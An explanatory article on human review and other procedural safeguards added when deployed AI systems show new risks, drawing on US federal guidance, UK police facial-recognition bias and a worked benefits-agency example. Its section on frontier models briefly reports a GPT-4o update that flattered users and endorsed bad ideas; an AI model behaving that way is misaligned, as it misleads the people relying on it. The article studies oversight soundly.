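# Added human oversight and other procedural safeguards as responses to newly found AI risks to rights and safety

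## What a procedural safeguard is and when it is called for

A procedural safeguard is a change to how people use, check or correct the outputs of an AI system. It differs from a technical mitigation, which changes the system itself, for instance by retraining the model or blocking one of its functions. Organisations add procedural safeguards when they find that a system already in use is harming people in a way they had not planned for, and when switching it off would also cause harm. The usual example is added human review, in which a person examines an individual output before or after it takes effect. Human review is part of human oversight, which covers all the arrangements that let people monitor a system and intervene.

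### How AI outputs enter decisions

Some AI outputs go through several people before they affect anyone. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes how British police use facial recognition to identify an unknown person from an image, perhaps one from a doorbell camera. An algorithm compares the image with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, a trained operator looks at the candidates it returns, and an investigating officer must then find other evidence before acting on a match. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. Fewer people are involved in a benefits office, where a model recommends stopping a payment and a caseworker approves the letter. A hospital model may suggest a diagnosis to a doctor. A driving system steers and brakes by itself unless a driver takes over.

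Human oversight does not remove the risk of using an AI system. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, defines AI risk in its 2024 memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The definition applies whether the system merely informs a decision or carries it out, and whether or not a human oversees the system. It also covers a system that silently fails to act, which would include a hospital model that fails to flag a patient who needs treatment.

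OMB divided the AI systems it was concerned about into two classes. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation that has a legal, material or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to essential services. Stopping somebody's benefits is an example. AI is safety-impacting if it can seriously harm human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable assets, as when a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Medical diagnosis is on both of OMB's lists, presumably because a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient and also deprive them of treatment. The distinction matters for safeguards because a fatal crash cannot be reversed, while an agency can often repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, though not always in time for the recipient to pay the rent.

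The running example is an invented benefits agency whose model recommends stopping payment in 1,000 cases a month. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system, and the company that built the model is the provider. About 50 of the recommendations used to be wrong each month, meaning that the claimant still qualified for the money. Monitoring now finds 100 wrong ones a month, so about 50 more claimants each month could lose income they depend on. The agency hesitates to switch the model off because the other 900 recommendations are right.

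Suppose the agency has caseworkers review every recommendation before a payment stops. Their catch rate is the share of the 100 wrong recommendations that they correct. Their false reversal rate is the share of the 900 right ones that they overturn. To bring the monthly harm back to 50, they would need to catch half the errors, and for each percentage point of false reversals they would overturn nine right recommendations. The errors they miss are part of the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place.

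### Emerging risks and how they come to light

An emerging risk is a risk that is new, has changed, or has only now come to notice in a system already in use. The agency's extra 50 errors could have any of these origins:

- The system changed. The provider shipped a new version, and it misreads the earnings of part-time workers.
- The surroundings changed while the model stayed the same. Legislators amended the eligibility rules, or a payroll database that feeds the model switched to a different format.
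- Only the checking changed. The agency began to examine its files more closely and found that the true figure had been 100 all along.

The remedy depends on what caused the fault. Restoring the previous version of the model fixes a bad update, but it doesn't help when a rule has been amended, because the previous version would misapply the new rule too. If the fault has been there since the model went live, the agency should review the case of everyone whose payment it has stopped since then.

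OMB's rule on discrimination had a similar list. It required agencies to watch for unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to the context of use or the associated data. The memorandum's paragraph E covers old faults that surface late, which are the hardest to fit into that list, because it required agencies to review whether their practices dealt adequately with "new and existing risks".

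British police have had to deal with a fault of this kind in their database's face-search algorithm, which dates from 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 already showed more false positives for women than for men. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Ministers heard in October 2024, according to the timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The date on which such a risk "emerges" therefore depends on whose knowledge counts.

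Tests before release cannot find all of these risks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards institute NIST, points out that most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and that many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. Warnings of the remaining risks therefore have to come from the system's use after release, and they can come through several channels.

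Performance checks are the most direct. Staff take a sample of outputs, work out the right answers independently and count the errors. If the sample is large enough, a bad update should show up within weeks, and statistical testing can separate a real rise in errors from chance. Checkers also need to compare error rates across groups, because the average can be low even when one group bears most of the errors. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, did this for the police algorithm. At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database. But at certain settings it produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the UK data protection regulator,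 calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, whether from the technology's design, the training data or the make-up of the watchlist.

Complaints and appeals can expose faults that no one thought to test for, and OMB told agencies with customer-facing services to consider customer feedback in their reviews. But people complain or appeal only if they know that something went wrong and have the energy to contest it, so a low number is weak evidence that a system is working well. Incident reports have a similar weakness, because somebody must first recognise the incident. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. The comparison between groups had uncovered a serious bias that did not appear in the incident record.

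Periodic review is the slowest and broadest channel. Paragraph D of M-24-10 required agencies to run ongoing procedures to detect a decline in the system's functioning and changes in its impact on rights and safety. Paragraph E separately required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification. The review had to include new testing in real conditions, and an internal authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system had to take part. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's reply to public comments, explains that monitoring looks mainly at technical performance, while the review reconsiders whether the context, risks, benefits and needs have changed. At the benefits agency, monitoring would detect the rise from 50 to 100, and reviewers would consider whether a model built for the old eligibility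 rules should still be used under the new ones.

Detecting a problem is only useful if somebody knows what to do next, and often nobody does. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in the NIST workshops who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Paragraph F of M-24-10

Federal agencies had such a plan, at least in outline, in section 5(c)(iv)(F) of M-24-10. That section remains the clearest official statement of the idea, although OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The replacement still requires agencies to apply "appropriate mitigations" and to stop using the AI if proper mitigation is not possible.

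An agency may identify a new or significantly altered risk through monitoring, periodic review or "other mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to include an appeal or a newspaper story. It must then update the AI or add "procedural or manual mitigations, such as more stringent human intervention requirements". OMB did not rank these options, and an agency could use both. For example, the benefits agency might ask the provider for a retrained model and have caseworkers review every recommendation until it arrives.

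Next the agency has to review its earlier precautions. A significant modification can make existing training or documentation inaccurate, and agencies had to update or repeat any precautions it had undermined. This step is easy to forget when the change looks like office procedure. If the benefits agency's manual still tells caseworkers to approve recommendations unless a claimant objects, the new review will seldom happen in practice. The agency may also need to revise its impact assessment, tests and public description of the system.

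As a last step, the agency must stop using the AI "as soon as is practicable" if the risk exceeds an acceptable level and mitigation does not sufficiently reduce it. Paragraph F gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the benefits agency would have to decide for itself whether 50 wrongful recommendations a month had ever been acceptable or whether it had just become used to them.

The wording of this step changed between the draft and the final text. The draft that OMB (2023) put out for comment required agencies to stop where mitigation "is not practicable". Extra human review is nearly always practicable because a manager can order it quickly, so an agency could have argued that it could continue as long as it had some measure to apply. Under the final version, whether an agency must stop depends on whether the measures sufficiently reduce the risk. An agency that adds reviewers without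 measuring what they catch cannot know whether it has met that requirement.

### Telling a procedural change from a technical one

Raising an alert threshold is a hard case. A face-search system scores each comparison and returns only the candidates above a set level. When the bias came to light in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. Council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey record that this significantly reduced the bias and that the share of searches producing possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the old threshold came back a month later. We can't tell from the percentages how many of the lost matches were correct, or therefore how much the higher threshold hindered real detective work.

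Changing the threshold was a technical mitigation because the threshold is part of the system and moving it changes the output, even though a police body ordered the change and no engineer retrained anything. It would have been a procedural safeguard if the council had left the setting alone and told operators to disregard any match below a certain score. The two approaches have nearly the same aim but can fail in different ways. A setting applies to every search, and operators never see the matches it removes. An instruction leaves weak matches on the screen, so a careful operator may spot a true one, but a hurried operator may act on a false one.

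An agency may still have to test a procedural change, because OMB defined a significant modification to include changes in the conditions or context of use that meaningfully alter the system's impact on rights or safety. Whether a change is procedural or technical matters more for who can make it and how soon. A deployer can usually change its own staff's instructions at once, but it may depend on the provider for a new model. The police waited more than a year for a replacement algorithm, which was due for operational testing in early 2026.

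In the meantime they relied on human checks, reissuing training and guidance to remind users that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match. The Home Office maintained that these checks had always been in place. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, quoted by the news site DIGIT, said it was clear that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards. Later evidence favours the commissioners' view. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Reminding people about an existing check is a weak response to a newly found risk when some of the people who must carry out the check have not understood it.

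A procedural safeguard also needs time to work. The benefits agency can hold a letter for two days while a caseworker reads the file, but there is no time for a person to step in when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. When immediate human intervention is not practicable for a decision, paragraph H of M-24-10 required a fail-safe, a state that the system enters by itself to limit harm.

Unlike both kinds of mitigation, shutdown ends the organisation's reliance on the outputs entirely, though very heavy review can come close to this. If caseworkers at the benefits agency decided all 1,000 cases afresh without seeing the recommendation, the model would only determine which files they open. It would still have some influence, because claimants whose files it never selected would face no review. If the agency also selected the files another way, the model would effectively be shut down.

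## The responses available short of shutdown

The benefits agency has at least eleven ways to respond to its extra errors short of switching the model off. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest. Its figures come from the running example and assume that each review takes 20 minutes, except senior sign-off, which takes five.

| Response | How it reduces harm | Fault it suits | Time to start | Cost |
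|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Staff learn which outputs to doubt | Staff misread outputs, or the error is easy to spot | Same day for a warning, weeks for a course | A few hours per caseworker |
| Review of a sample | Reviewers correct some errors and learn where the rest lie | A fault of unknown size or location | Same day | 33 hours a month for 100 cases |
| Review of every adverse output | A caseworker can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect | Errors that show in the case file | Days, if staff are free | 333 hours a month |
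| Second independent reviewer | One person catches what the other missed | Slips and differences of judgement | Days to weeks | 667 hours a month for both reviewers |
| Senior sign-off | An accountable official can refuse | Rare decisions with severe or permanent effects | Same day | 83 hours of senior time a month |
| New threshold | The system drops its weaker outputs | Errors that cluster at low scores | Same day, if the deployer controls the setting | Correct outputs lost along with wrong ones |
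| Retraining or a patch | The system stops making the error | A known fault in the model or its data feed | Weeks to more than a year | Development and fresh testing |
| Exclusion of a group, place or use | The system no longer handles the cases it gets wrong | Errors concentrated in one kind of case | Days | Manual work on the excluded cases |
| Limits on users or volume | Fewer people meet the fault | A fault nobody has located, or misuse by a few users | Hours to days | Slower service |
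| Return to an earlier version | The old behaviour comes back | A bad update | Hours to days, if the provider kept the old version | Lost improvements |
| Partial suspension with a manual fallback | People decide the affected cases without the system | A severe fault that nobody can yet explain | Days, if staff still know the manual process | Full decision time for every affected case |

### Changing what staff do

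A warning works only if staff can recognise the error. If a provider's update causes an AI system to misread the earnings of part-time workers, the agency using it can email its caseworkers the same day and ask them to check payslips in those cases. Telling them that one recommendation in ten is wrong would help much less, because they wouldn't know which files to check.

Reviewing a sample corrects few errors by itself. A random tenth of the 1,000 recommendations would contain about ten of the 100 wrong ones, and reviewers who caught half of those would spare five claimants. The sample is mainly useful for finding the other 90 errors. If six of the ten involve part-time workers, the agency has a hint about where to look, though ten errors are too few to confirm a pattern.

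If reviewers check every output that goes against a claimant, all 100 wrongly treated claimants have a chance of correction. But reviewers can catch only the errors that the evidence in front of them reveals. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a study of checks on food-assistance cases in the United States, assumes that an AI tool reading the case documents would miss income from a job the applicant never disclosed. A caseworker who reads only those documents has the same difficulty. At the benefits agency, if the payroll feed supplies a wrong earnings figure and the reviewer's screen shows the same figure, the recommendation will look right.

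A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, and the agency keeps paying if either objects. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 75 of the 100 errors, because only a quarter get past both. They also overturn about 36 correct recommendations, up from 18 with one reviewer. But if both rely on the same wrong figure, they still catch only about 50 errors, and the agency has doubled its staff hours for almost no gain. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's verdict, and preferably with other evidence, such as a phone call to the claimant.

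Senior sign-off suits decisions that are few and serious. An official who must approve 1,000 letters a month will end up signing them in bulk, but the same official could take real responsibility for deciding whether the system's error rate is tolerable. British regulators have pressed police forces on this wider responsibility. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the data protection regulator made 107 recommendations across five forces that use facial recognition, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

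### Changing or confining the system

Retraining can remove the cause of an error, but it can also move errors from one group of people to another. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that varied the prompt and output format. Accuracy against human coders' labels stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Some of this was ordinary noise, as two runs of the same set-up disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. A retrained model could differ by more. If a patch brings the benefits agency back to 50 errors a month, some of those errors may affect claimants whom the faulty version would have treated correctly, so the agency needs to test the patch on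 individual cases as well as on the total.

Going back to an earlier version is much faster, provided that the provider has kept it.

Exclusion is most useful when the agency knows where the errors are. Suppose part-time workers make up 200 of the 1,000 cases and 60 of the 100 errors. The agency could have people decide those 200 cases instead of the model. Even at 40 minutes each, twice the usual time, this would take 133 hours, less than half the time needed to review every case, and it would address most of the errors. Exclusion is less attractive when the people excluded also lose a benefit. According to the Home Office, police use face searches to identify missing and dead people as well as suspects. A force that stopped searching for Black women's faces would produce fewer false matches but would also find fewer missing Black women.

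The agency can limit volume without understanding the fault. If it accepts only 500 recommendations a month, the expected number of wrong ones falls from 100 to its old level of 50. The error rate is still 10% for the remaining claimants, and about 450 correct recommendations go unused. This limit may be acceptable for a month while engineers look for the cause.

Partial suspension goes further, and organisations sometimes choose it without being ordered to. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO reports that the force did this before the regulator's audit began. Officers could still look for wanted people without the technology. A benefits agency that had let its experienced caseworkers go when it bought an AI model would have no such fallback, or would have to rebuild one before suspending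 the model.

### What it costs to review everything

One thousand 20-minute reviews a month take about 333 hours. If leave, meetings and other duties leave each caseworker 130 hours a month for reviews, the agency needs between two and three full-time people. Chohlas-Wood puts experienced reviewers at $40 an hour including benefits, which makes the monthly cost about $13,300. If the reviewers catch half of the 100 errors, each correction would cost the agency about $267.

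The total depends heavily on the 20 minutes allowed for each review. In one US state that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes a case when they checked only income, and about seven and a half when they checked more. At those speeds, 1,000 reviews would take roughly 83 or 125 hours, but a five-minute check leaves most of the case unexamined. In his own simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking each of twelve categories of information takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in that category. On that assumption, a 20-minute review covers two categories, perhaps earnings and housing costs, and on average misses half the errors in them.

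An agency with only 200 hours a month can review 600 cases properly and leave 400 waiting, or it can cut every review to 12 minutes. The queue may be less harmful here, since claimants keep receiving money while they wait, but managers will be tempted to shorten reviews because the monthly figures include the queue but don't measure how thorough reviews are. For people applying for a benefit, the queue would be more harmful than shorter reviews, and Chohlas-Wood warns that extra checks before payment could slow approvals.

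Better targeting lowers the cost of human review. Chohlas-Wood simulated two aids for reviewers, a statistical score that ranks cases by their risk of error and AI flags that point to a particular discrepancy in the file. The aim was to bring a state's payment error rate below 6%, the level at which a 2025 law will make states pay part of the benefit costs. Reviewers with risk scores alone could do this in 25 of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, and reviewers with both aids could do it in 26. Where both approaches succeeded, using the scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as using both aids.

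Much of that advantage follows from the simulation's assumptions that reviewers would spend five minutes on each real error the AI flagged and succeed 80% of the time. Chohlas-Wood varied these figures widely and the combination was still cheaper in most places, but he leaves open whether AI can find such errors reliably enough in practice. The error rate also covers errors in the amounts paid to eligible households, so the result does not show whether fewer people would wrongly lose their benefits, which is the problem the benefits agency faces.

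### Routing cases to reviewers

Routing goes further than ranking because the system acts on most of its outputs automatically and sends only uncertain or high-stakes cases to a person. For example, if the model has low confidence in 300 of its 1,000 recommendations, and those 300 contain 70 of the 100 errors, then 100 hours of review give caseworkers a chance to catch 70% of the errors.

Yorke tested a rule of this kind on the parliamentary questions. Each label came with a score between 0 and 1, and any label scoring below 0.99 would go to a reviewer. Under the default set-up, the rule picked out 36.0% of the labels. By the accuracy figures Yorke gives, these included about 240 of the 365 labels that disagreed with the human coders, so the rule was useful. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the same rule picked out only 0.9% of the labels, including about six of the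 378 disagreements, because nearly every label scored close to 1, whether it was right or wrong.

The measurement may explain part of the problem. Yorke took the score from one point in the model's text, and when the model reasoned first, that point may have come before the final answer. The experiment therefore does not prove that reasoning makes a model overconfident. Either way, the practical result would be much the same for an agency that relies on such a rule. After a change that looked harmless, the review queue would almost empty, and managers might mistake that for an improvement.

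Another common rule is to run several versions of the model and send a case to a person when they disagree. This has the same weakness. All eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, and for 191 of those the shared label differed from the human one. Routing by disagreement would have let through more than half of the default set-up's apparent errors. (Some of these may be mistakes by the human coders, or questions that fit two topics.)

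Sending only low-confidence cases to human reviewers is especially weak against newly found risks, because a confidence score reflects patterns the model learned earlier. When legislators change the eligibility rules, a model trained on the old rules applies them with as much confidence as before. If a payroll database starts to report annual earnings in the monthly column, a claimant's income appears twelve times higher, and the model's confidence that payment should stop may rise. Routing by confidence therefore works best on familiar borderline cases, where the model has learned to give low scores because errors are common.

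An agency can choose which cases a person reviews based on the consequences of a mistake instead of the model's confidence. For example, it might send a reviewer every case in which a household would lose its only income. It should also review a random sample of the cases where the model is confident, because otherwise nobody will look at the errors the routing rule misses.

### Why safety engineers prefer design changes

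Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. The usual version, which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health promotes, has five levels. The best measure is to eliminate the hazard, and the next best is to substitute something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as a guard over a blade, rank third. Administrative controls, such as rules, training and warning signs, rank fourth, and protective equipment ranks last. Measures rank higher the less they depend on people behaving well, so a guard that protects tired and alert workers equally ranks above a rule that workers must remember every time.

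In workplace safety terms, human review of AI outputs is an administrative control. It depends on a caseworker reading the thousandth file as carefully as the first, even when nine in ten recommendations are right. Changing a threshold or blocking a function is closer to an engineering control, such as a machine guard. No longer using the model for a type of decision is elimination.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows a similar order. Article 9(5) applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many systems used in policing and public benefits. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Second, they must put mitigation and control measures in place, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate. Third, they must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Added human review fits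 most naturally among the control measures, and a reissued training manual belongs to the third step.

Procedures can start the same day, while a new model may take a year, during which claimants lose money. This is a good reason to begin with a procedure, but it does not show that the procedure is enough or that it should still be the main protection a year later. An agency can reduce the risk that the extra review continues by default by setting a date on which it lapses unless somebody justifies it again.

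Some design changes can be made as quickly as human review can be added. A deployer that controls a threshold can change it in an afternoon, and a provider can often restore an earlier version within a day or so. When such a fix is available, speed is not a reason to choose a slow reviewer instead.

A better objection to applying the hierarchy mechanically is that changing a classifier often replaces one kind of error with another, so someone has to decide which errors matter more. A guard over a blade, by contrast, usually reduces output only slightly.

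### The police threshold

In the autumn of 2024, British police raised the face-search threshold and then lowered it again. Later laboratory figures give a better idea of the trade-off involved.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test in which an algorithm searched a set of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group, for the faces of 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets. In 3,513 searches, the set included another photograph of the volunteer, which the algorithm should have found. In another 3,914 searches, the set had no photograph of the volunteer, so any face the algorithm returned above the threshold was a false match.

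| Threshold | True match found | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The hundredfold gap between Black and white women occurs at a threshold of 0.80. According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold police now use. But the Home Office said the current threshold has a success rate of over 99%, which in the laboratory's figures fits thresholds somewhat below 0.80, where false matches are more common for everyone. This inference relies on a test with different photographs, so it gives only a rough idea of the threshold police use.

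In the test, a modest increase in the threshold seems worthwhile. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than nine-tenths of the false matches and loses fewer than two true matches in a hundred. Raising it to 0.90 removes all the false matches and loses about seven true ones in a hundred. The police saw a far larger effect, with the share of searches returning any possible match falling by three-quarters. Many of the lost matches may have been false, but the higher threshold probably removed many true ones too, because the volunteers' photographs in the test were generally clear, and a blurred doorbell image of the right man will score lower than a clear one. The police could have found out how many were true by following up a sample of the lost matches before they reversed the decision, but none of the published accounts mentions such a check.

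A higher threshold would not have removed every inequality. At 0.90, the algorithm found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Missed matches and false matches harm different people, however. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, but the chiefs had set out to reduce the harm from false matches, which may bring police to the door of someone whose photograph happens to be in the database.

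After the old threshold was restored, the main protection was officers' visual checks. The laboratory had not tested these checks because it had excluded operators' decisions from its work. The checks are also hard, because the false candidates an operator sees have been selected for their resemblance to the person in the image.

The threshold also determines how much checking there is to do. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the police inspectorate as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That would be about 18,000 searches with possible matches to check each month. The higher threshold would have left about a fifth as many, so the same staff could have spent roughly five times as long on each.

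The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had mentioned the bias despite regular meetings. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to "luck" than to design.

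According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. So two years after the police chose procedure over a technical change, the procedure was sometimes unreliable and the fault in the algorithm remained.

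The Home Office is also planning longer-term remedies. It has selected an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national facial matching service. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promises legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. But police technology projects have a mixed record. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which opened on 25 November, notes that attempts to modernise the national database failed in terms of time, cost and quality.

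### Corrections to frontier models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have a different set of options, because they usually control the system but can't see most of the decisions people make with it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of responses for when a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) turns out to be dangerous after release. It borrows the idea of an incident response plan from cybersecurity. A developer could block particular users or admit only approved ones, limit how often people can call the model, filter its outputs, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses and, finally, withdraw the model.

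That list includes little human review of individual outputs, because a chatbot answers in seconds. Its measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy and no restriction is enforceable. The three authors therefore advised developers to keep control of access, and to agree with business customers beforehand that sudden restrictions might be necessary. Withdrawing a model can harm a hospital that has built a service on it, much as switching off an agency's payment system can harm claimants.

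Developers have since used most of these measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. By the company's account, it changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after release, began restoring the previous version on the Monday, and needed about 24 hours to finish. The new instructions reduced the harm while the rollback, a more complete fix, was under way. The company's tests before release had looked good, and it had overruled some expert testers who felt that something was off.

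After lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat within a month. It set a daily time limit for them until then. The company also had to introduce age checks to identify which users were under 18.

In January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, some of them children, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, but subscribers still could. Within about a week, after protests from several governments, the company blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing. The first measure would have suited a fault that appeared only under heavy use, but this harm came from the function itself, and a subscriber could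 do as much damage with it as anyone else.

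## What counts as real human review

Lawyers and researchers call careful human review "meaningful" or "effective", mostly interchangeably. Review is meaningful when the reviewer's verdict depends on whether the model's output is right and settles what happens to the person affected. A caseworker who reads a claimant's file and telephones the employer is reviewing the model's recommendation, while one who clicks "approve" on 1,000 letters in a morning reviews very little.

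Real review needs a catch rate well above the false reversal rate. A caseworker who approves everything scores zero on both. One who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both, which at the benefits agency means correcting about 50 wrong recommendations and overturning about 450 right ones. The coin-tosser disagrees with the model about half the time, but neither caseworker's decisions depend on whether the model was right. An agency can calculate these rates only where it knows the right answers, so researchers and courts mostly look at the conditions in which the reviewer works.

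### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

The usual labels describe where a person stands in the process. Someone is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until they approve, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself while they watch and can step in. In review after the fact, someone examines a decision that has already taken effect. At the benefits agency, a caseworker in the loop would approve each letter, a supervisor on the loop would watch the letters go out and could halt them, and an auditor would examine the payments stopped last month.

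The labels help show what happens when nobody acts. Claimants keep receiving money if the caseworker in the loop falls ill, but the letters still go out when a supervisor on the loop is ill.

We can't judge how good a human review is from where it sits in the process. An auditor with an hour for each file, access to tax records and authority to restore payments does more real reviewing than an approver who has ten seconds to look at one screen, even though the audit comes too late to help someone pay that month's rent. British police have two people review every face-search match, but inspectors still found investigators who did not know what a match meant.

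### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and work out what a person needs to achieve it. They propose that an effective overseer must meet all four of these conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a worker who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it is expensive.

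Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The reviewer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would happen if they did. A caseworker might need the claimant's file, an explanation of the model's output and a warning that the model has been misreading part-time earnings.

Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. A reviewer can lose it through lack of sleep or because of the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

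A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give proper weight to other people's interests. The extreme counterexample in the paper is a racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting roles are probably a more common problem. For example, a caseworker with a monthly target for stopped payments has a reason not to look hard for errors.

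Reviewers' motivation also depends on the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, which helps explain the frustration, but caseworkers facing 1,000 files may well feel the same. Participants were more positive about approaches such as concentrating on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses.

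The four conditions are useful for identifying what a review lacks. They are harder to use as a pass-fail test, because power and knowledge need only be "sufficient" and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. An agency may learn whether its caseworkers know enough only by measuring how many errors they catch.

### From one reviewer to a whole arrangement

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions. It shares two authors with the earlier paper, so it is not independent support for the approach. The biggest change is that it assesses oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Under that standard, an agency can't show its oversight is effective just by describing its reviewers' powers and training.

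They also divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and change the system or the work around it, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. These layers matter for newly found risks because no caseworker could tell from individual files that monthly errors had risen from 50 to 100. An analyst could see the rise in the totals but would be too removed from the files to correct a current claimant's case. The caseworker and the analyst need a way to share information.

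The framework splits epistemic access into whether the information is available, whether the reviewer notices it and whether they interpret it correctly. A payslip may sit in a database that the caseworker cannot open. It may go unnoticed on page 40 of a file they can open, or they may find it and mistake an annual figure for a monthly one. Each problem needs a different remedy, and training would help mainly with misinterpretation. Gaube and colleagues also split the power to intervene into the reviewer's capability and the feasibility of the intervention. A caseworker might have full authority to override the model but no time to do so.

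Oversight can also be more or less ambitious. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot bad outputs. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. The benefits agency needs at least error detection, because its model gives no sign when it fails.

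Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. They did not measure whether using the template reduces harm.

### How the law tests human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for certain contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person, because the article doesn't cover decisions with genuine human involvement.

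In their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), Europe's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements correspond roughly to causal power and epistemic access. The guidelines offer much less on reviewers who are tired or have the wrong incentives.

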